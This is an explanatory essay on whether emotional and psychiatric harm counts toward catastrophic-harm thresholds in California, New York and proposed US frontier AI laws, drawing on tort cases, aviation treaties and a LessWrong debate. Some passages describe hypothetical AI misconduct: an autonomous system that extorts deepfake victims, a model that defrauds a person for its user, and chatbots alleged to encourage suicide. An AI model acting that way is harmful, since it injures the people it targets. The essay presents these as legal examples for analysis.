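# Whether emotional and psychological harm should count toward catastrophic damage thresholds in AI law

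## Damage thresholds in frontier AI law and the question of emotional harm

A catastrophic threshold is the number of deaths or injuries, or the amount of damage, above which a law on the most powerful AI models applies. California sets it at death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Statutes use the terms "critical harm", "catastrophic risk" or "catastrophic harm" for what exceeds the threshold. The definitions mostly cover deaths, injuries, lost property and failing infrastructure, and the main ones do not mention emotional harm. Emotional harm includes distress, such as fear, humiliation or grief, and psychiatric injury, which a clinician can diagnose. Because AI systems can inflict such harm on thousands of people at little cost, some people have asked whether it does or should count toward the threshold.

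### How a threshold works

These laws limit both the models and the harms they cover. They apply to frontier models, which Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes as large, general-purpose systems that developers train on vast datasets and reuse across many applications. Lawmakers needed a test that was easier to check, so they chose computing power. In California and New York, a general-purpose model is a frontier model if its training took more than 10^26 operations (single steps of arithmetic). Both states reserve their heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

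The catastrophic threshold limits which harms the law covers. California's current law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to a loss above the threshold, in a single incident and through certain listed kinds of conduct. A developer therefore has to apply the threshold to events that have not happened, considering whether its model could help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people in one incident. An accident that would kill 20 people falls outside the definition, however likely it is, and is left to other laws.

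Lawmakers have given fairly consistent reasons for drawing such a line. The findings that open California's law refer to alerting the public to serious risks from the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". When critics attacked an earlier Californian bill as too burdensome, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection answered that the bill would prohibit the use of a model "only in extreme cases". The Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte promoted a federal bill in similar terms, as oversight of the largest developers and the most advanced models. The threshold is thus partly a political bargain in which industry accepts new duties on condition that they concern rare and very large events.

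California's findings do not explain why the threshold is 50 people rather than 20 or 200. The law requires the state's Department of Technology to reconsider each year which models and developers the law should cover, but this review does not include the definition of catastrophic risk, which contains the threshold. Adding emotional harm to the definition would probably take a new act of the legislature.

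### Negligence, strict liability and damages

A threshold law adds to tort law, the ordinary rules under which people sue those who have wronged them. Most such suits rest on negligence, the failure to take reasonable care, meaning the care a sensible person would take in the same position. The victim has to prove both the failure and the harm it caused. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) pointed out that this standard already applies to AI developers. A developer who carelessly released a model that caused a disaster would face lawsuits even without a threshold law.

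Under strict liability, a victim need not prove fault. Courts have long applied this rule to unusually dangerous activities such as blasting with explosives. The victim must still show that the blast caused the damage, but the blaster is liable even if careful. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, wrote the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026) as a model bill for state legislatures. It would extend strict liability to frontier developers, but only for harm above the bill's threshold. In a summary of the bill, the Future of Life Institute (2026) argued that victims cannot realistically prove negligence while a few companies keep their decisions about design, training and safety private.

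A victim who wins a lawsuit usually receives compensatory damages, a sum meant to make up for the loss. Part of it covers financial losses, such as medical bills, missed wages or a wrecked car. Another part, called non-economic damages, covers suffering, which has no market price. Punitive damages are separate and are meant to punish the defendant.

"Damages" are the money a court might award for a loss, while "damage" is the loss itself. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), the earlier bill, set its threshold at $500 million "of damage", but popular summaries, including thezvi's *Guide to SB 1047*, often changed this to "damages". The difference matters because a threshold limited to property harm would never count humiliation or fear, whereas one that includes whatever a court might award would give them a dollar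 value, and the total across many victims might be large enough to count as a catastrophe.

### Laws and bills from 2024 to 2026

California's legislature passed that earlier bill, SB 1047, in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. On 29 September 2025 he signed a milder successor, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls it the first frontier AI safety law in the United States. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and its final, amended text on 27 March 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois has enacted its own law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). A separate Illinois bill, SB 3444, would limit when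 people can sue developers over large-scale harm, as Tech Newsday reported in April in *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026). The Future of Life Institute's model bill and the federal FRONTIER Act both appeared in July 2026. In October the press obtained a draft federal bill by the AI developer Anthropic. It would let the government block a model only above the threshold, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Safety advocates objected that this would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and Anthropic promised a revision, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). On 19 November three members of Congress outlined the SAFE AI Act in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office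 of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). By 4 December it was one of three serious federal bills, alongside the MONITOR Act and a revised FRONTIER Act, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

The dollar threshold doubled between SB 1047 and SB 53, and later texts have mostly kept the higher figure. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats California's threshold almost word for word, and the July text of *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026) uses the same numbers.

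| Text | Status | People | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | Veto, September 2024 | "Mass casualties", with no number | At least $500 million of damage |
| SB 53, California | In force since January 2026 | Death or serious injury of more than 50 | More than $1 billion in property |
| RAISE Act, New York | In force from January 2027 | Death or serious injury of more than 50 | More than $1 billion in property |
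| SB 3444, Illinois | Bill, 2026 | Death or serious injury of 100 or more | At least $1 billion in property |
| Future of Life Institute's model bill | Proposal, July 2026 | 100 deaths, or substantial physical injury or illness of 500 | More than $1 billion in property |
| FRONTIER Act, federal | Bill, text of July 2026 | Death or serious injury of more than 50 | More than $1 billion in property |
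| Anthropic's draft, federal | Draft, October 2026 | Death or serious injury of more than 50 | More than $1 billion in damage |

### The question of September 2024 and two examples

The question of emotional harm came up while Newsom was still deciding on SB 1047. On 9 September 2024, leogao (2024) argued in *My takes on SB-1047*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, that the bill deserved support. The pseudonymous writer had read the full text, checked some basics of tort law with a law professor, and found the final version "quite mild", with obligations only for models that cost a great deal to train. A reader who was less sure asked in the comments why sexual deepfakes, or fraud with cloned voices, would not reach the bill's threshold. After getting no answer, the reader asked again in a separate post.

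The reader argued that some frauds cost $500 million, and that a jury might value the harm to thousands of children that highly if someone used a model to make sexual images of them, especially if extortion followed. The reader thought a bill that covered such cases would not be mild, because it would in effect outlaw the open release of models that generate video and sound. The replies dealt mostly with the bill's wording and ended in disagreement.

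Two examples, both close to that exchange, show what is in dispute. A sexual deepfake is a realistic sexual image, video or recording of a real person, made with AI and without that person's consent. Suppose someone runs a website where users upload ordinary photographs of classmates, colleagues or former partners and get sexual deepfakes back. After a year, the tool has produced images of 10,000 people. Human users chose each victim and requested each image. The victims have not been physically attacked or lost any property, but many live with shame and fear, and some develop a psychiatric injury such as post-traumatic stress disorder. Most of this is plausible. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1111 (Ashby)* (2026), an analysis of a bill on digital replicas, describes apps that make realistic imitations of people as widely available and the effects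 on those people as potentially "devastating".

The other example is an automated blackmail system. It gathers photographs from social media, makes a sexual deepfake of each person, emails the victim a demand for money and publishes the image if the victim doesn't pay. A criminal started the system, but no human chooses the victims or reads the messages. The emotional harm is much the same as with the website, but victims who pay also lose money, and some victims may take their own lives, so the case mixes emotional harm with losses that threshold laws plainly recognise. California and New York also list extortion among the crimes in their definitions.

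Both examples assume that someone uses a frontier model. Image generators generally take far less computing power to train than the largest general-purpose models, so many of the deepfake apps now in use probably fall outside these laws, regardless of what the laws count as harm. The assumption becomes more realistic as general-purpose models gain the ability to generate images and video and carry out whole tasks.

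### Two disputes

In both examples the harm is spread over many people, and each person's loss is far below the threshold. With 10,000 victims, the harm would have to average $100,000 per person to reach $1 billion, or $50,000 to reach SB 1047's $500 million threshold.

One dispute is over whether anyone can supply such a figure. Courts routinely put sums on suffering, which suggests that measuring it is at least possible. But a court does so for one claimant at a time, after the event and after hearing evidence, whereas a developer would have to estimate the total before release, for victims nobody can yet identify. Small differences in the estimate for each victim also produce large differences in the total. If reasonable people could value the harm to one victim at anything from $10,000 to $200,000, the deepfake website would have caused between $100 million and $2 billion of harm, and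 nobody could say whether it had crossed the threshold.

The other dispute is about what a catastrophe law is for, so even perfect measurement would not settle it. On one view, serious harm to 10,000 people is large-scale whatever its kind, and a law that counts property damage should count it too. On the opposing view, such laws are workable only because they are narrow. The LessWrong edition of the *Guide to SB 1047* relayed a warning from the economist Tyler Cowen and the policy writer Dean Ball that regulators, once established, look for more to regulate. One reader of the guide imagined a governor who sees a misleading picture online and calls the attorney general to have the chatbot behind it shut down. People who share this worry can still support helping deepfake victims through other laws. Congress is discussing both kinds of law. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp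 Down On AI Harms* reported that a House Democrat floated a draft to make it easier to sue AI developers on the same day that a leading Senate Democrat presented a framework for "catastrophic" risks.

The reader who raised the matter in 2024 wanted to know what SB 1047 would do. Lawyers answer that kind of question by reading a statute's definitions, and the answer can differ from one statute to the next. What lawmakers ought to count is a separate question. A court could find that SB 53 excludes emotional distress, and California might still have good reason to include it. A loosely worded clause could also cover emotional distress when no legislator intended it to. Both disputes mainly concern what the law should count, but a proposal to add emotional harm makes sense only where the existing text excludes it.

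## Distress, psychiatric injury and physical injury

The victim of a single sexual deepfake can suffer humiliation, illness, the loss of a job and a ruined reputation among people who think it is real. Tort law treats these as separate harms with separate rules. "Emotional harm" covers only some of them, and the category can be very large or fairly small depending on how it is defined.

### Kinds of harm

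Physical injury is harm to the body. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*, a summary of tort law that US courts often follow, counts illness, disease and death as bodily harm, along with wounds and broken bones. Emotional distress consists of feelings. The California Supreme Court's *Thing v. La Chusa* (1989) lists "fright, nervousness, grief, anxiety, worry, mortification, shock, humiliation and indignity" among the kinds of distress for which victims can recover money. A person can suffer any of these for an hour or for years without being ill.

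Psychiatric injury requires a diagnosis, and strong feeling alone is not enough for one. For post-traumatic stress disorder, the American Psychiatric Association's manual requires exposure to actual or threatened death, serious injury or sexual violence, followed by symptoms that last more than a month and cause significant distress or impairment. Clinicians could disagree about whether a faked sexual image meets the exposure requirement. A victim who does not meet it may still have a psychiatric injury, such as major depression.

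A statute that mentions only bodily harm may leave some room for argument about psychiatric injury, because the line between mental and bodily injury has never been firm. In 1896 the California Supreme Court heard the case of a woman who developed a nervous disorder after a railway wrongly put her off a train, and it ruled that the disorder was a bodily injury. In *Molien v. Kaiser Foundation Hospitals* (1980), the same court quoted an earlier edition of the Restatement, which excluded temporary fright and humiliation from bodily harm but accepted that courts might class "long continued mental disturbance" as illness.

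Reputational harm is damage to what other people think of the victim, and it can occur before she knows about it. A deepfake that viewers believe may damage her standing with an employer, while one clearly labeled as fake may humiliate her without harming her reputation. The usual remedy is a defamation suit, which covers false statements that damage a person's reputation.

Economic loss is loss of money. It can follow from another injury, as when a patient misses work, or it can stand alone, in which case lawyers call it pure economic loss. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a model that defrauds an innocent person to keep its user's business profitable. The victim has lost only money, and under ordinary negligence rules she usually cannot recover it from the developer. A payment to a blackmailer is also pure economic loss.

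Emotional harm can mean all distress or only psychiatric injury, and most arguments about thresholds change with the definition. Suppose that nearly all of the deepfake website's 10,000 victims suffer distress and that 500 of them develop a psychiatric injury. If psychiatric injury counted as serious injury, those 500 would be about ten times the number California requires, and nobody would have to put a monetary value on their suffering. Distress short of illness could hardly count as serious injury, so it would have to count towards the $1 billion threshold, and somebody would have to put a monetary value on it. The smaller group could therefore cross a threshold more easily than the larger one, provided that the law treated all the victims as part of one incident.

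Under the wide meaning, retiring a chatbot could also count as a catastrophe. When OpenAI withdrew the model GPT-4o in August 2025, some ChatGPT users described something close to bereavement. Ramakrishnan cites this as a reason not to impose a general duty on developers to avoid causing severe emotional distress, because such a duty might make them liable for retiring a model. If a million users each suffered distress valued at $1,000, the harm would total $1 billion. The narrow meaning largely avoids this problem, because requiring a diagnosis would exclude most of those users.

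But the narrow meaning excludes victims who endure years of humiliation without breaking down, and it can miss people who never see a clinician. It may also delay the count, since some disorders appear months after the event.

Engineers face a similar choice when they decide which risks a safety assessment should cover. The traditional answer is physical harm to people, property and the environment, which *Risk of What?* (Fearnley, Cairns and colleagues, 2025) traces to the nuclear, aviation and similar industries of the 1950s to 1980s. Physical harm was easy to observe and politically uncontroversial, and the systems of that period could do little other damage. For AI, the paper proposes adding psychological harm as worth preventing in its own right. It would leave out systemic harms, such as discrimination or the erosion of democratic norms, because existing methods of assessing risk could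 not handle them. The proposal is closer than most tort law to a catastrophe law, because it concerns risks that a developer has to assess in advance. However, its category of psychological harm includes emotional as well as cognitive effects, so a law that adopted the category would still have to specify how severe the effects must be.

### Emotional harm in US tort law

US courts have long awarded damages for distress that accompanies a physical injury or another recognised wrong. A driver who breaks a pedestrian's leg pays for her fear as well as her hospital bills. Lawyers call the damages for fear "parasitic" because they depend on the other injury. Courts can also award damages for distress when the wrong involves no physical injury, as with false imprisonment, libel or invasion of privacy. A deepfake victim may well be able to sue the person who made the image for one of these wrongs.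 She will find it harder to sue the model's developer, who did not choose her as a target or publish anything about her.

Courts later began to allow claims for emotional harm alone, starting with cases of deliberate conduct. In 1952 the California Supreme Court awarded damages for fright to a rubbish collector named Siliznoff, who had taken over a customer from a member of a trade association. The association's representatives had threatened to beat him and wreck his truck unless he paid. Nobody had touched him, but the court accepted that freedom from emotional distress deserves protection in its own right. Every US jurisdiction now recognises such claims. Under the Restatement, they require extreme and outrageous conduct, intent or recklessness, and severe emotional harm. A claim against a criminal who ran the automated blackmail system would probably meet all three conditions.

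A developer rarely intends the harm when someone else misuses its model, so a suit against it would usually rest on negligence, where the limits on recovery are much tighter. Under the impact rule, a victim of carelessness could recover for fright only if something had physically touched her at the time. The danger zone rule dropped the contact requirement but still required her to have been close enough to be at risk herself. In *Amaya* (1963), the California Supreme Court feared a "fantastic realm of infinite liability" and rejected the claim of a mother who had watched a truck run over her 17-month-old son.

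Five years later the court overruled that decision in *Dillon v. Legg*. A driver had killed a young girl crossing a street while her mother and sister watched. The sister might have been inside the danger zone and the mother was outside it, so under the old rule only the sister's claim could go ahead. The court let the mother sue as well. It told judges to consider how near a witness had been to the accident, whether she had seen it or heard of it later, and how closely she was related to the victim.

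*Molien* also removed the requirement of physical injury. A doctor at a Kaiser hospital had wrongly told a woman that she had syphilis, and the hospital instructed her to inform her husband. The diagnosis gave each reason to suspect the other of infidelity, and the marriage broke up. The California Supreme Court allowed the husband's claim, although he had no physical injury, because the negligence was directed at him as well as at his wife, making him a "direct victim" rather than a bystander. Instead of physical injury, the court required "serious" distress, meaning more than a reasonable, normally constituted person could adequately cope with. That standard falls between the wide and narrow meanings of emotional harm because it excludes passing upset but does not require a psychiatric diagnosis.

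By 1989 the California Supreme Court thought the claims had spread too far. Maria Thing learned from her daughter that a car had hit her son. She ran to the scene, found him bloody and unconscious in the road, and believed he was dead. Her claim failed because she had neither seen nor heard the collision. Since that case, a bystander in California must be closely related to the injured person, must be present and aware that the event is causing injury, and must suffer serious distress beyond what an uninvolved witness would feel. In *Downey v. City of Riverside* (2024), the court kept these conditions but interpreted them somewhat generously. A mother had heard her daughter's car crash over the telephone, and the court held that she did not need to know at that moment how the city's road markings might have contributed.

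The Restatement has a similar bystander rule. When negligence causes someone sudden, serious bodily injury, a close family member who perceives the event as it happens can recover for serious emotional harm. In *Philibert v. Kluser* (2016), the Oregon Supreme Court replaced its impact rule with this one, and it rejected a rule that would let bystanders recover whenever their distress was foreseeable. The Restatement lets direct victims recover when the negligence put them in danger of immediate bodily harm, or when it occurred in certain activities or relationships where carelessness is especially likely to cause serious emotional harm. A standard example is the handling of a relative's corpse. Rabin (2009) notes that these negligence provisions were new in the third edition, whereas the rule on deliberate infliction was carried over from the second.

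Victims of AI systems fit these exceptions badly. Ramakrishnan describes an underage user who suffers severe distress after a model interacts with him in a sexualised way. The user has not watched a relative die and was never in danger of a physical accident, and courts have rarely found the relationship between a manufacturer and a customer special enough to create a duty. A person shown in a deepfake is in an even weaker position, since she may never have used the product. Ramakrishnan proposes a duty to take care not to release models whose behaviour would be a crime or an intentional tort if a human did it. That would cover a model that carries out extortion by itself, but not grief over a retired chatbot, because retiring a product is not a wrong. Because the duty depends on the model's conduct, it does not need a definition of emotional harm broad enough to include every upset user.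 It would fit the blackmail system better than the deepfake website, where people choose the victims and request the images.

### Why courts set limits

Judges worried partly about false claims. An X-ray can show a broken leg, but a jury may have little evidence of fear except the victim's word, so courts used physical injury as a rough test of honesty. The majority in *Molien* thought this a poor test because it allowed claims for distress that accompanied a trivial physical injury, barred claims for severe distress without one, and gave people a reason to exaggerate their headaches and nausea. Justice Clark's dissent relied on a 1944 review of 301 cases of injury from psychic causes, which found adequate proof of causation in only 55. The review predates modern diagnostic manuals. A deepfake case differs from most cases of fright because the image survives, and the demand for money may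 too. These prove the wrong, but not how badly the victim suffered.

Another worry was the number of possible claimants. A car crash may distress anyone who hears about it, not only the people the car hits. Rabin traces this "floodgates" fear to the early twentieth century. In an earlier article, which the California Supreme Court quoted in *Thing*, he observed that foreseeability "provides virtually no limit on liability for nonphysical harm". The argument applies only partly to AI. Everyone in the website's images is a direct victim, and the site's records might even list them, so a court could define the group of claimants. But that group could be very large, because anyone with a photograph online could become a victim, and no equivalent of the danger zone limits the number. Counting the distress of parents and partners as well would multiply the total, which the bystander rules exist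 largely to prevent.

The courts also objected to liability out of proportion to fault. The judges in *Thing* did not want a driver who carelessly looks away for a second, a fairly ordinary lapse, to owe damages to an unlimited group. They added that nobody could insure against such a risk at an acceptable cost. The objection is much weaker when the harm is deliberate, as it is with a blackmailer, and stronger for a developer that took some precautions but not enough. Grey argues in *The Future of Emotional Harm* that scientific advances have discredited many of the reasons for treating emotional harm as second-class. Better science can help to show that an injury is real and what caused it, but it does much less to answer the objection about proportion, which is a judgement about how much liability should follow from one careless act.

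These reasons all concern who may sue and for how much, so they apply directly to a bill that makes developers pay for catastrophic harm. They apply less strongly to a law that uses its threshold mainly to decide which risks a developer must plan for, because planning for a risk does not expose the developer to a claim from every victim.

### Aircraft, nuclear plants and defective products

Laws on large accidents offer a closer comparison, because their drafters also had to decide which harms an industry should be liable for. The Warsaw Convention of 1929 made airlines liable for a passenger's death, wounding or other "bodily injury", in French *lésion corporelle*. In May 1983, an Eastern Airlines jet lost all three engines soon after leaving Miami. The crew told passengers that they would have to ditch in the Atlantic, but then restarted one engine and landed safely. A group of passengers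 sued for mental distress alone. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected their claims in *Eastern Airlines, Inc. v. Floyd* (1991), holding unanimously that the treaty did not cover purely mental injury.

The *Floyd* judges relied partly on what lawyers would have understood in 1929, when many countries did not compensate mental injury at all. When the drafters of a later rail treaty wanted to include mental injury, they wrote "physique ou mentale" into the text. The court also considered the air treaty's purpose, which was to help a new industry grow by limiting what airlines might owe, originally to about $8,300 per passenger. Finally, the judges thought that many countries would object to strict liability for mental distress, because courts had traditionally demanded a high standard of proof for such claims. That point is relevant to AI bills that combine strict liability with a catastrophic threshold.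 The protection of a young industry also resembles the bargain behind frontier AI laws, but the judges were interpreting a decision made in 1929 and did not say that it was still the right one.

An exclusion of this kind can leave a victim with no claim. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *El Al Israel Airlines, Ltd. v. Tsui Yuan Tseng* (1999), a passenger sued over an intrusive security search that had caused her no bodily injury. She could not recover under the treaty, and the court held that the treaty also barred her from suing under New York tort law. A narrow definition of harm is far worse for victims when the law also displaces other remedies.

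The Montreal Convention of 1999, which replaced the Warsaw treaty for most international flights, kept the words "bodily injury". Skrine's *Psychological Injury Equals Bodily Injury*, a law firm's note, points out that the convention does not mention psychological injury. Even so, in 2022 the EU's Court of Justice reached the opposite result from *Floyd*. The Court of Justice case, described in Deka Chambers' *Psychological Injury and the Montreal Convention* (2022), began when an engine exploded as a Laudamotion flight left London for Vienna. During the evacuation, a blast from the other engine threw a passenger several metres. She had no physical injury, but doctors later diagnosed post-traumatic stress disorder. The court ruled that the airline had to compensate such an injury in the same way as a bodily one. Passengers who were only frightened still have no claim, because the injury must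 seriously affect the passenger's health and need medical treatment, a condition summarised in *Case Laudamotion*, a commentary in the journal *Air and Space Law*.

Under the older approach, compensation for a psychiatric injury can depend on its cause. In the Australian case *Casey v. Pel-Air*, according to the law firm Stewarts, a passenger had post-traumatic stress disorder from the incident itself and a major depressive disorder caused by her physical injuries. The court compensated her for the depression but not for the post-traumatic stress disorder.

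US nuclear law has required physical harm. The Price-Anderson Act, which Congress passed in 1957 to organise compensation for reactor accidents, defines a nuclear incident as an event that causes "bodily injury, sickness, disease, or death", or damage to property or loss of its use. In *In re Berg Litigation* (2002), a case about radiation from the Hanford plutonium works in Washington State, a federal appeals court ruled that people without a physical injury could not recover damages for emotional distress.

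The nuclear system also has a threshold similar to those in AI law. If the Nuclear Regulatory Commission declares an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", operators lose several legal defences, including that they were not negligent. One of the commission's tests for substantial damage is whether five or more people outside the site died or entered hospital within 30 days, with objective clinical evidence of physical injury. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, more than 100,000 people left their homes, many of them in fear, but the commission found that the accident did not qualify. A threshold limited to physical harm can thus exclude a frightening event that affects a whole region, and the nuclear rules are designed to do this.

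The European Union has taken the opposite approach in its 2024 Product Liability Directive, which makes manufacturers liable for harm caused by defective products without proof of fault. The directive expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. The harms it covers include "death or personal injury, including medically recognised damage to psychological health". An explanatory passage adds that the psychological damage should be medically certified, affect the victim's general state of health and potentially require therapy or treatment. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date.

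Drafters can use the directive's wording as a tested way to include psychiatric injury and exclude ordinary distress. The wording resembles the condition in the Laudamotion ruling, so European law now uses much the same boundary for aircraft and for software. The directive is not a catastrophe law, because it has no minimum number of victims. It also doesn't make every developer of an image generator liable for deepfakes, because a victim must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused her injury.

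### Four victims

The deepfake website and the automated blackmail system could produce victims with quite different legal positions. The last column of the table covers only the kind of harm, not whether there was enough of it or whether a threshold law's other conditions are met.

| Victim | Main harm | Emotional harm, wide meaning | Emotional harm, narrow meaning | Already a listed kind of harm? |
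|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humiliated by a deepfake | Distress, perhaps damage to reputation | Yes | No | No |
| Diagnosed with trauma | Psychiatric injury | Yes | Yes | Depends on "serious injury" |
| Pays a blackmailer | Economic loss | Only the fear | No, without a diagnosis | Yes, as lost property |
| Dies by suicide | Death | Only the suffering beforehand | Only an illness beforehand | Yes, as a death |

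The humiliated victim has a real grievance and possibly a good claim against whoever made the image, but she meets neither the test in the Laudamotion ruling nor the one in the EU directive. Only a law that counted distress itself would cover her. If viewers believed the image and her employer dismissed her, she would also lose wages, an economic loss that a threshold limited to property might well exclude.

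European product law recognises a diagnosed psychiatric injury, but *Floyd* would exclude the same injury if it happened on an aircraft. In California and New York, the victim counts toward the threshold only if "serious injury" includes psychiatric injury.

The victim who pays the blackmailer has lost money, which is property in the ordinary legal sense. Adding emotional harm to the law would add her fear to the total damage but would not change the status of the payment. If each victim paid $2,000, the system would need 500,000 paying victims to reach $1 billion.

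Suicides could exceed the limit of 50 people much faster, because each death counts towards it. If the blackmail system had 10,000 victims, 51 deaths, or about one in 200, would be enough. Causation is the harder issue. Courts traditionally treated suicide as the victim's own act, which broke the link to whoever had wronged her, but they made exceptions, for example where the wrong had caused a mental illness that led to the death. Ramakrishnan reports that state and federal courts are now hearing suits over suicides that chatbots allegedly encouraged. In a blackmail case, the relatives would have to connect the death to the threats and then to the model. They could attempt this without any change to the kinds of harm the law counts.

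## Whether California's and New York's texts already count emotional harm

A statute can cover a harm it never mentions if one of its general words is broad enough. In SB 1047 that word was "damage", while the best candidate in SB 53 and the RAISE Act is "injury". Most of the public argument has been about the wording of SB 1047, which never became law, and the later texts differ from it in ways that matter for emotional harm.

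Courts start from the ordinary meaning of a statute's words and turn to its history and purpose when the words are ambiguous. They also use rules of thumb. Two of these appear in *Almond Alliance of California v. Fish and Game Commission* (2022), a California Court of Appeal case about bumble bees that came up in the LessWrong exchange. Under *noscitur a sociis*, a word takes its meaning from the words around it. Under the rule against surplusage, a court avoids readings that make part of a statute redundant. Lawyers also presume that different words in one statute have different meanings. None of these rules binds a court, and they can support conflicting readings.

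### The condition and the amount in SB 1047

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) defined "critical harm" in four clauses. Clause A covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and clause B covered cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Clause C covered crimes that a model commits largely by itself, and clause D covered other grave harms. Deepfakes and blackmail could qualify only under clause C or D.

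Clause C covered mass casualties or at least $500 million "of damage" resulting from a model's conduct. The model had to act with limited human oversight, and its conduct had to result in "death, great bodily injury, property damage, or property loss". The conduct would also have to be a crime under the Penal Code if a human did it, and the crime had to be one that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence. The bill's main list of definitions covers 15 terms, including "computing cluster" and "person", but not "damage".

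The deepfake website would probably not meet the condition, because its users choose the victims and request every image. The automated blackmail system fits it much better, because no human supervises the system, extortion is a crime that requires intent, and victims who pay lose property.

ChristianKl raised the question on LessWrong. Another user, RamblinDash, answered that the $500 million counted only if it came from attacks on infrastructure, or from poorly supervised conduct that resulted in death, great bodily injury or a loss of property. RamblinDash concluded that emotional harm, however severe, could never reach the threshold. This is a fair paraphrase of clauses B and C, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because clause C lists results that the conduct must have and does not limit which harms count toward the total.

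ChristianKl asked in response whether one suicide and $500 million of emotional harm would be enough. On a literal reading they would, because the suicide satisfies the condition and the other victims' distress results from the same conduct. As ChristianKl pointed out, people who pay a blackmailer also suffer a property loss, so a single $100 payment would meet the condition without a suicide. To rule this out, RamblinDash needed a further argument that "damage" means only damage of the listed kinds.

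It can be argued that "damage" in clause C excluded emotional harm. Clause B used the same phrase about $500 million of damage for cyberattacks on infrastructure, where it most naturally means wrecked equipment and lost business. Courts generally give a repeated phrase one meaning, especially in consecutive clauses. The neighbouring terms in clause C are also physical or financial, and California's Penal Code defines great bodily injury as a significant or substantial physical injury. The literal reading would also have had a strange result, since $500 million of distress would have counted as critical harm only if a victim had also lost something, even just $100.

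The presumption about different words favours ChristianKl. Clause C uses "property damage" in its condition and plain "damage" in its amount, which suggests that plain "damage" is wider. But it could be wider without including distress. The drafters had good reason to count the hospital bills of injured people and the trade that a port loses while its computers are down, neither of which is property damage.

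A court would probably have chosen the narrower reading, although a short definition in the bill could have removed the ambiguity. Popular summaries tended to obscure this ambiguity. For example, thezvi's guide described the $500 million as damages to critical infrastructure, but that limit applied to clause B and not to clause C.

The bill's civil-penalty section reserved its largest penalties for violations that caused "death or bodily harm to another human", harm to property, or theft or misappropriation of property, or that posed an imminent threat to public safety. This list also omits emotional harm, which is weak support for the narrow reading. Legislators who meant to treat mass distress as a critical harm would probably have attached a penalty to causing it, but the section sets out when the state could seek money from a developer and doesn't define critical harm.

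### The catch-all for other grave harms

Clause D covered "other grave harms to public safety and security" comparable in severity to the harms in clauses A to C. RamblinDash, a commenter, doubted that a court would stretch the clause to cover emotional harm, because it is so different in kind from the other harms listed. This reasoning follows a rule lawyers call *ejusdem generis*, under which a general phrase at the end of a list covers only things of the same kind as the items before it.

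ChristianKl answered that severity presumably meant $500 million worth of harm. This is a reasonable reading of "comparable severity", because the drafters compared the scale of the harms, not their type. But the harm also had to be to "public safety and security", which restricts the type. ChristianKl thought "public safety" was broad enough to cover sexual images of children, partly because of an answer from ChatGPT, which is poor evidence of how a court would rule.

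The case for counting the blackmail system is stronger here too. Police would probably treat the extortion of thousands of children as a public safety matter. Humiliation alone is harder to describe that way, however many people suffer it. Even the blackmail would have to be comparable to mass casualties and attacks on infrastructure, and a court might well find it too different.

RobertM, who also replied to ChristianKl, offered to bet at 2:1 odds that the courts would not treat a large number of sexual deepfakes of children as a grave harm under clause D. If RobertM meant to risk two dollars to win one, the offer implied being more than two-thirds sure, but not certain. RobertM also conceded that laypeople can rarely be very sure about a legal question without studying the case law and consulting a specialist. Newsom vetoed the bill later that month, so the bet could not be settled.

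A commenter, Shankar Sivarajan, cited a case about bumble bees as a warning about how broadly California courts can read a list in a statute. The state's Endangered Species Act protects any native "bird, mammal, fish, amphibian, reptile, or plant". In 2018 conservation groups asked the Fish and Game Commission to protect four species of bumble bee. The commission accepted the bees as candidates for protection, and farming organisations sued. The California Court of Appeal sided with the commission, holding that the bees could qualify as fish.

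RamblinDash correctly replied that the case depended on a statutory definition. Since 1969 the Fish and Game Code has defined "fish" to include invertebrates, and a bee is an invertebrate. When the legislature passed the act in 1984, it also confirmed the protection of a land snail, which could only have qualified as a fish. SB 1047, by contrast, did not define "grave harms" at all, let alone define them to include distress.

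Still, the definition alone did not decide the bee case. The judges found it ambiguous because "invertebrate" might have meant only aquatic animals. They resolved the doubt partly by reading the act liberally, as Californian courts do with conservation laws, and they refused to let the neighbouring words narrow the term. The example therefore has some force, because it shows that a court can give a general word a surprisingly wide meaning when it thinks the law's purpose calls for it. When the state's Supreme Court declined to review the decision, Chief Justice Cantil-Sakauye wrote that the refusal was not an endorsement and that the legislature could amend the statute.

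Two commenters on thezvi's guide similarly disagreed over whether clause D could cover online misinformation. One was confident that judges would hold the state to the text. The other expected most of the effect to come from official guidance and developers' caution. If the second commenter is right, an ambiguous clause can change what developers do even if no court ever reads it broadly.

### Cheap image models and public information

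RobertM thought ChristianKl's example failed for two simpler reasons. One was that image models cost too little to train for SB 1047 to cover them. The bill applied to a model only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million, or if a developer had spent more than $10 million on further training of such a model. ChristianKl answered that a large multimodal model might produce sexual videos, which the image models of 2024 could not, and might imitate a voice more closely from less data.

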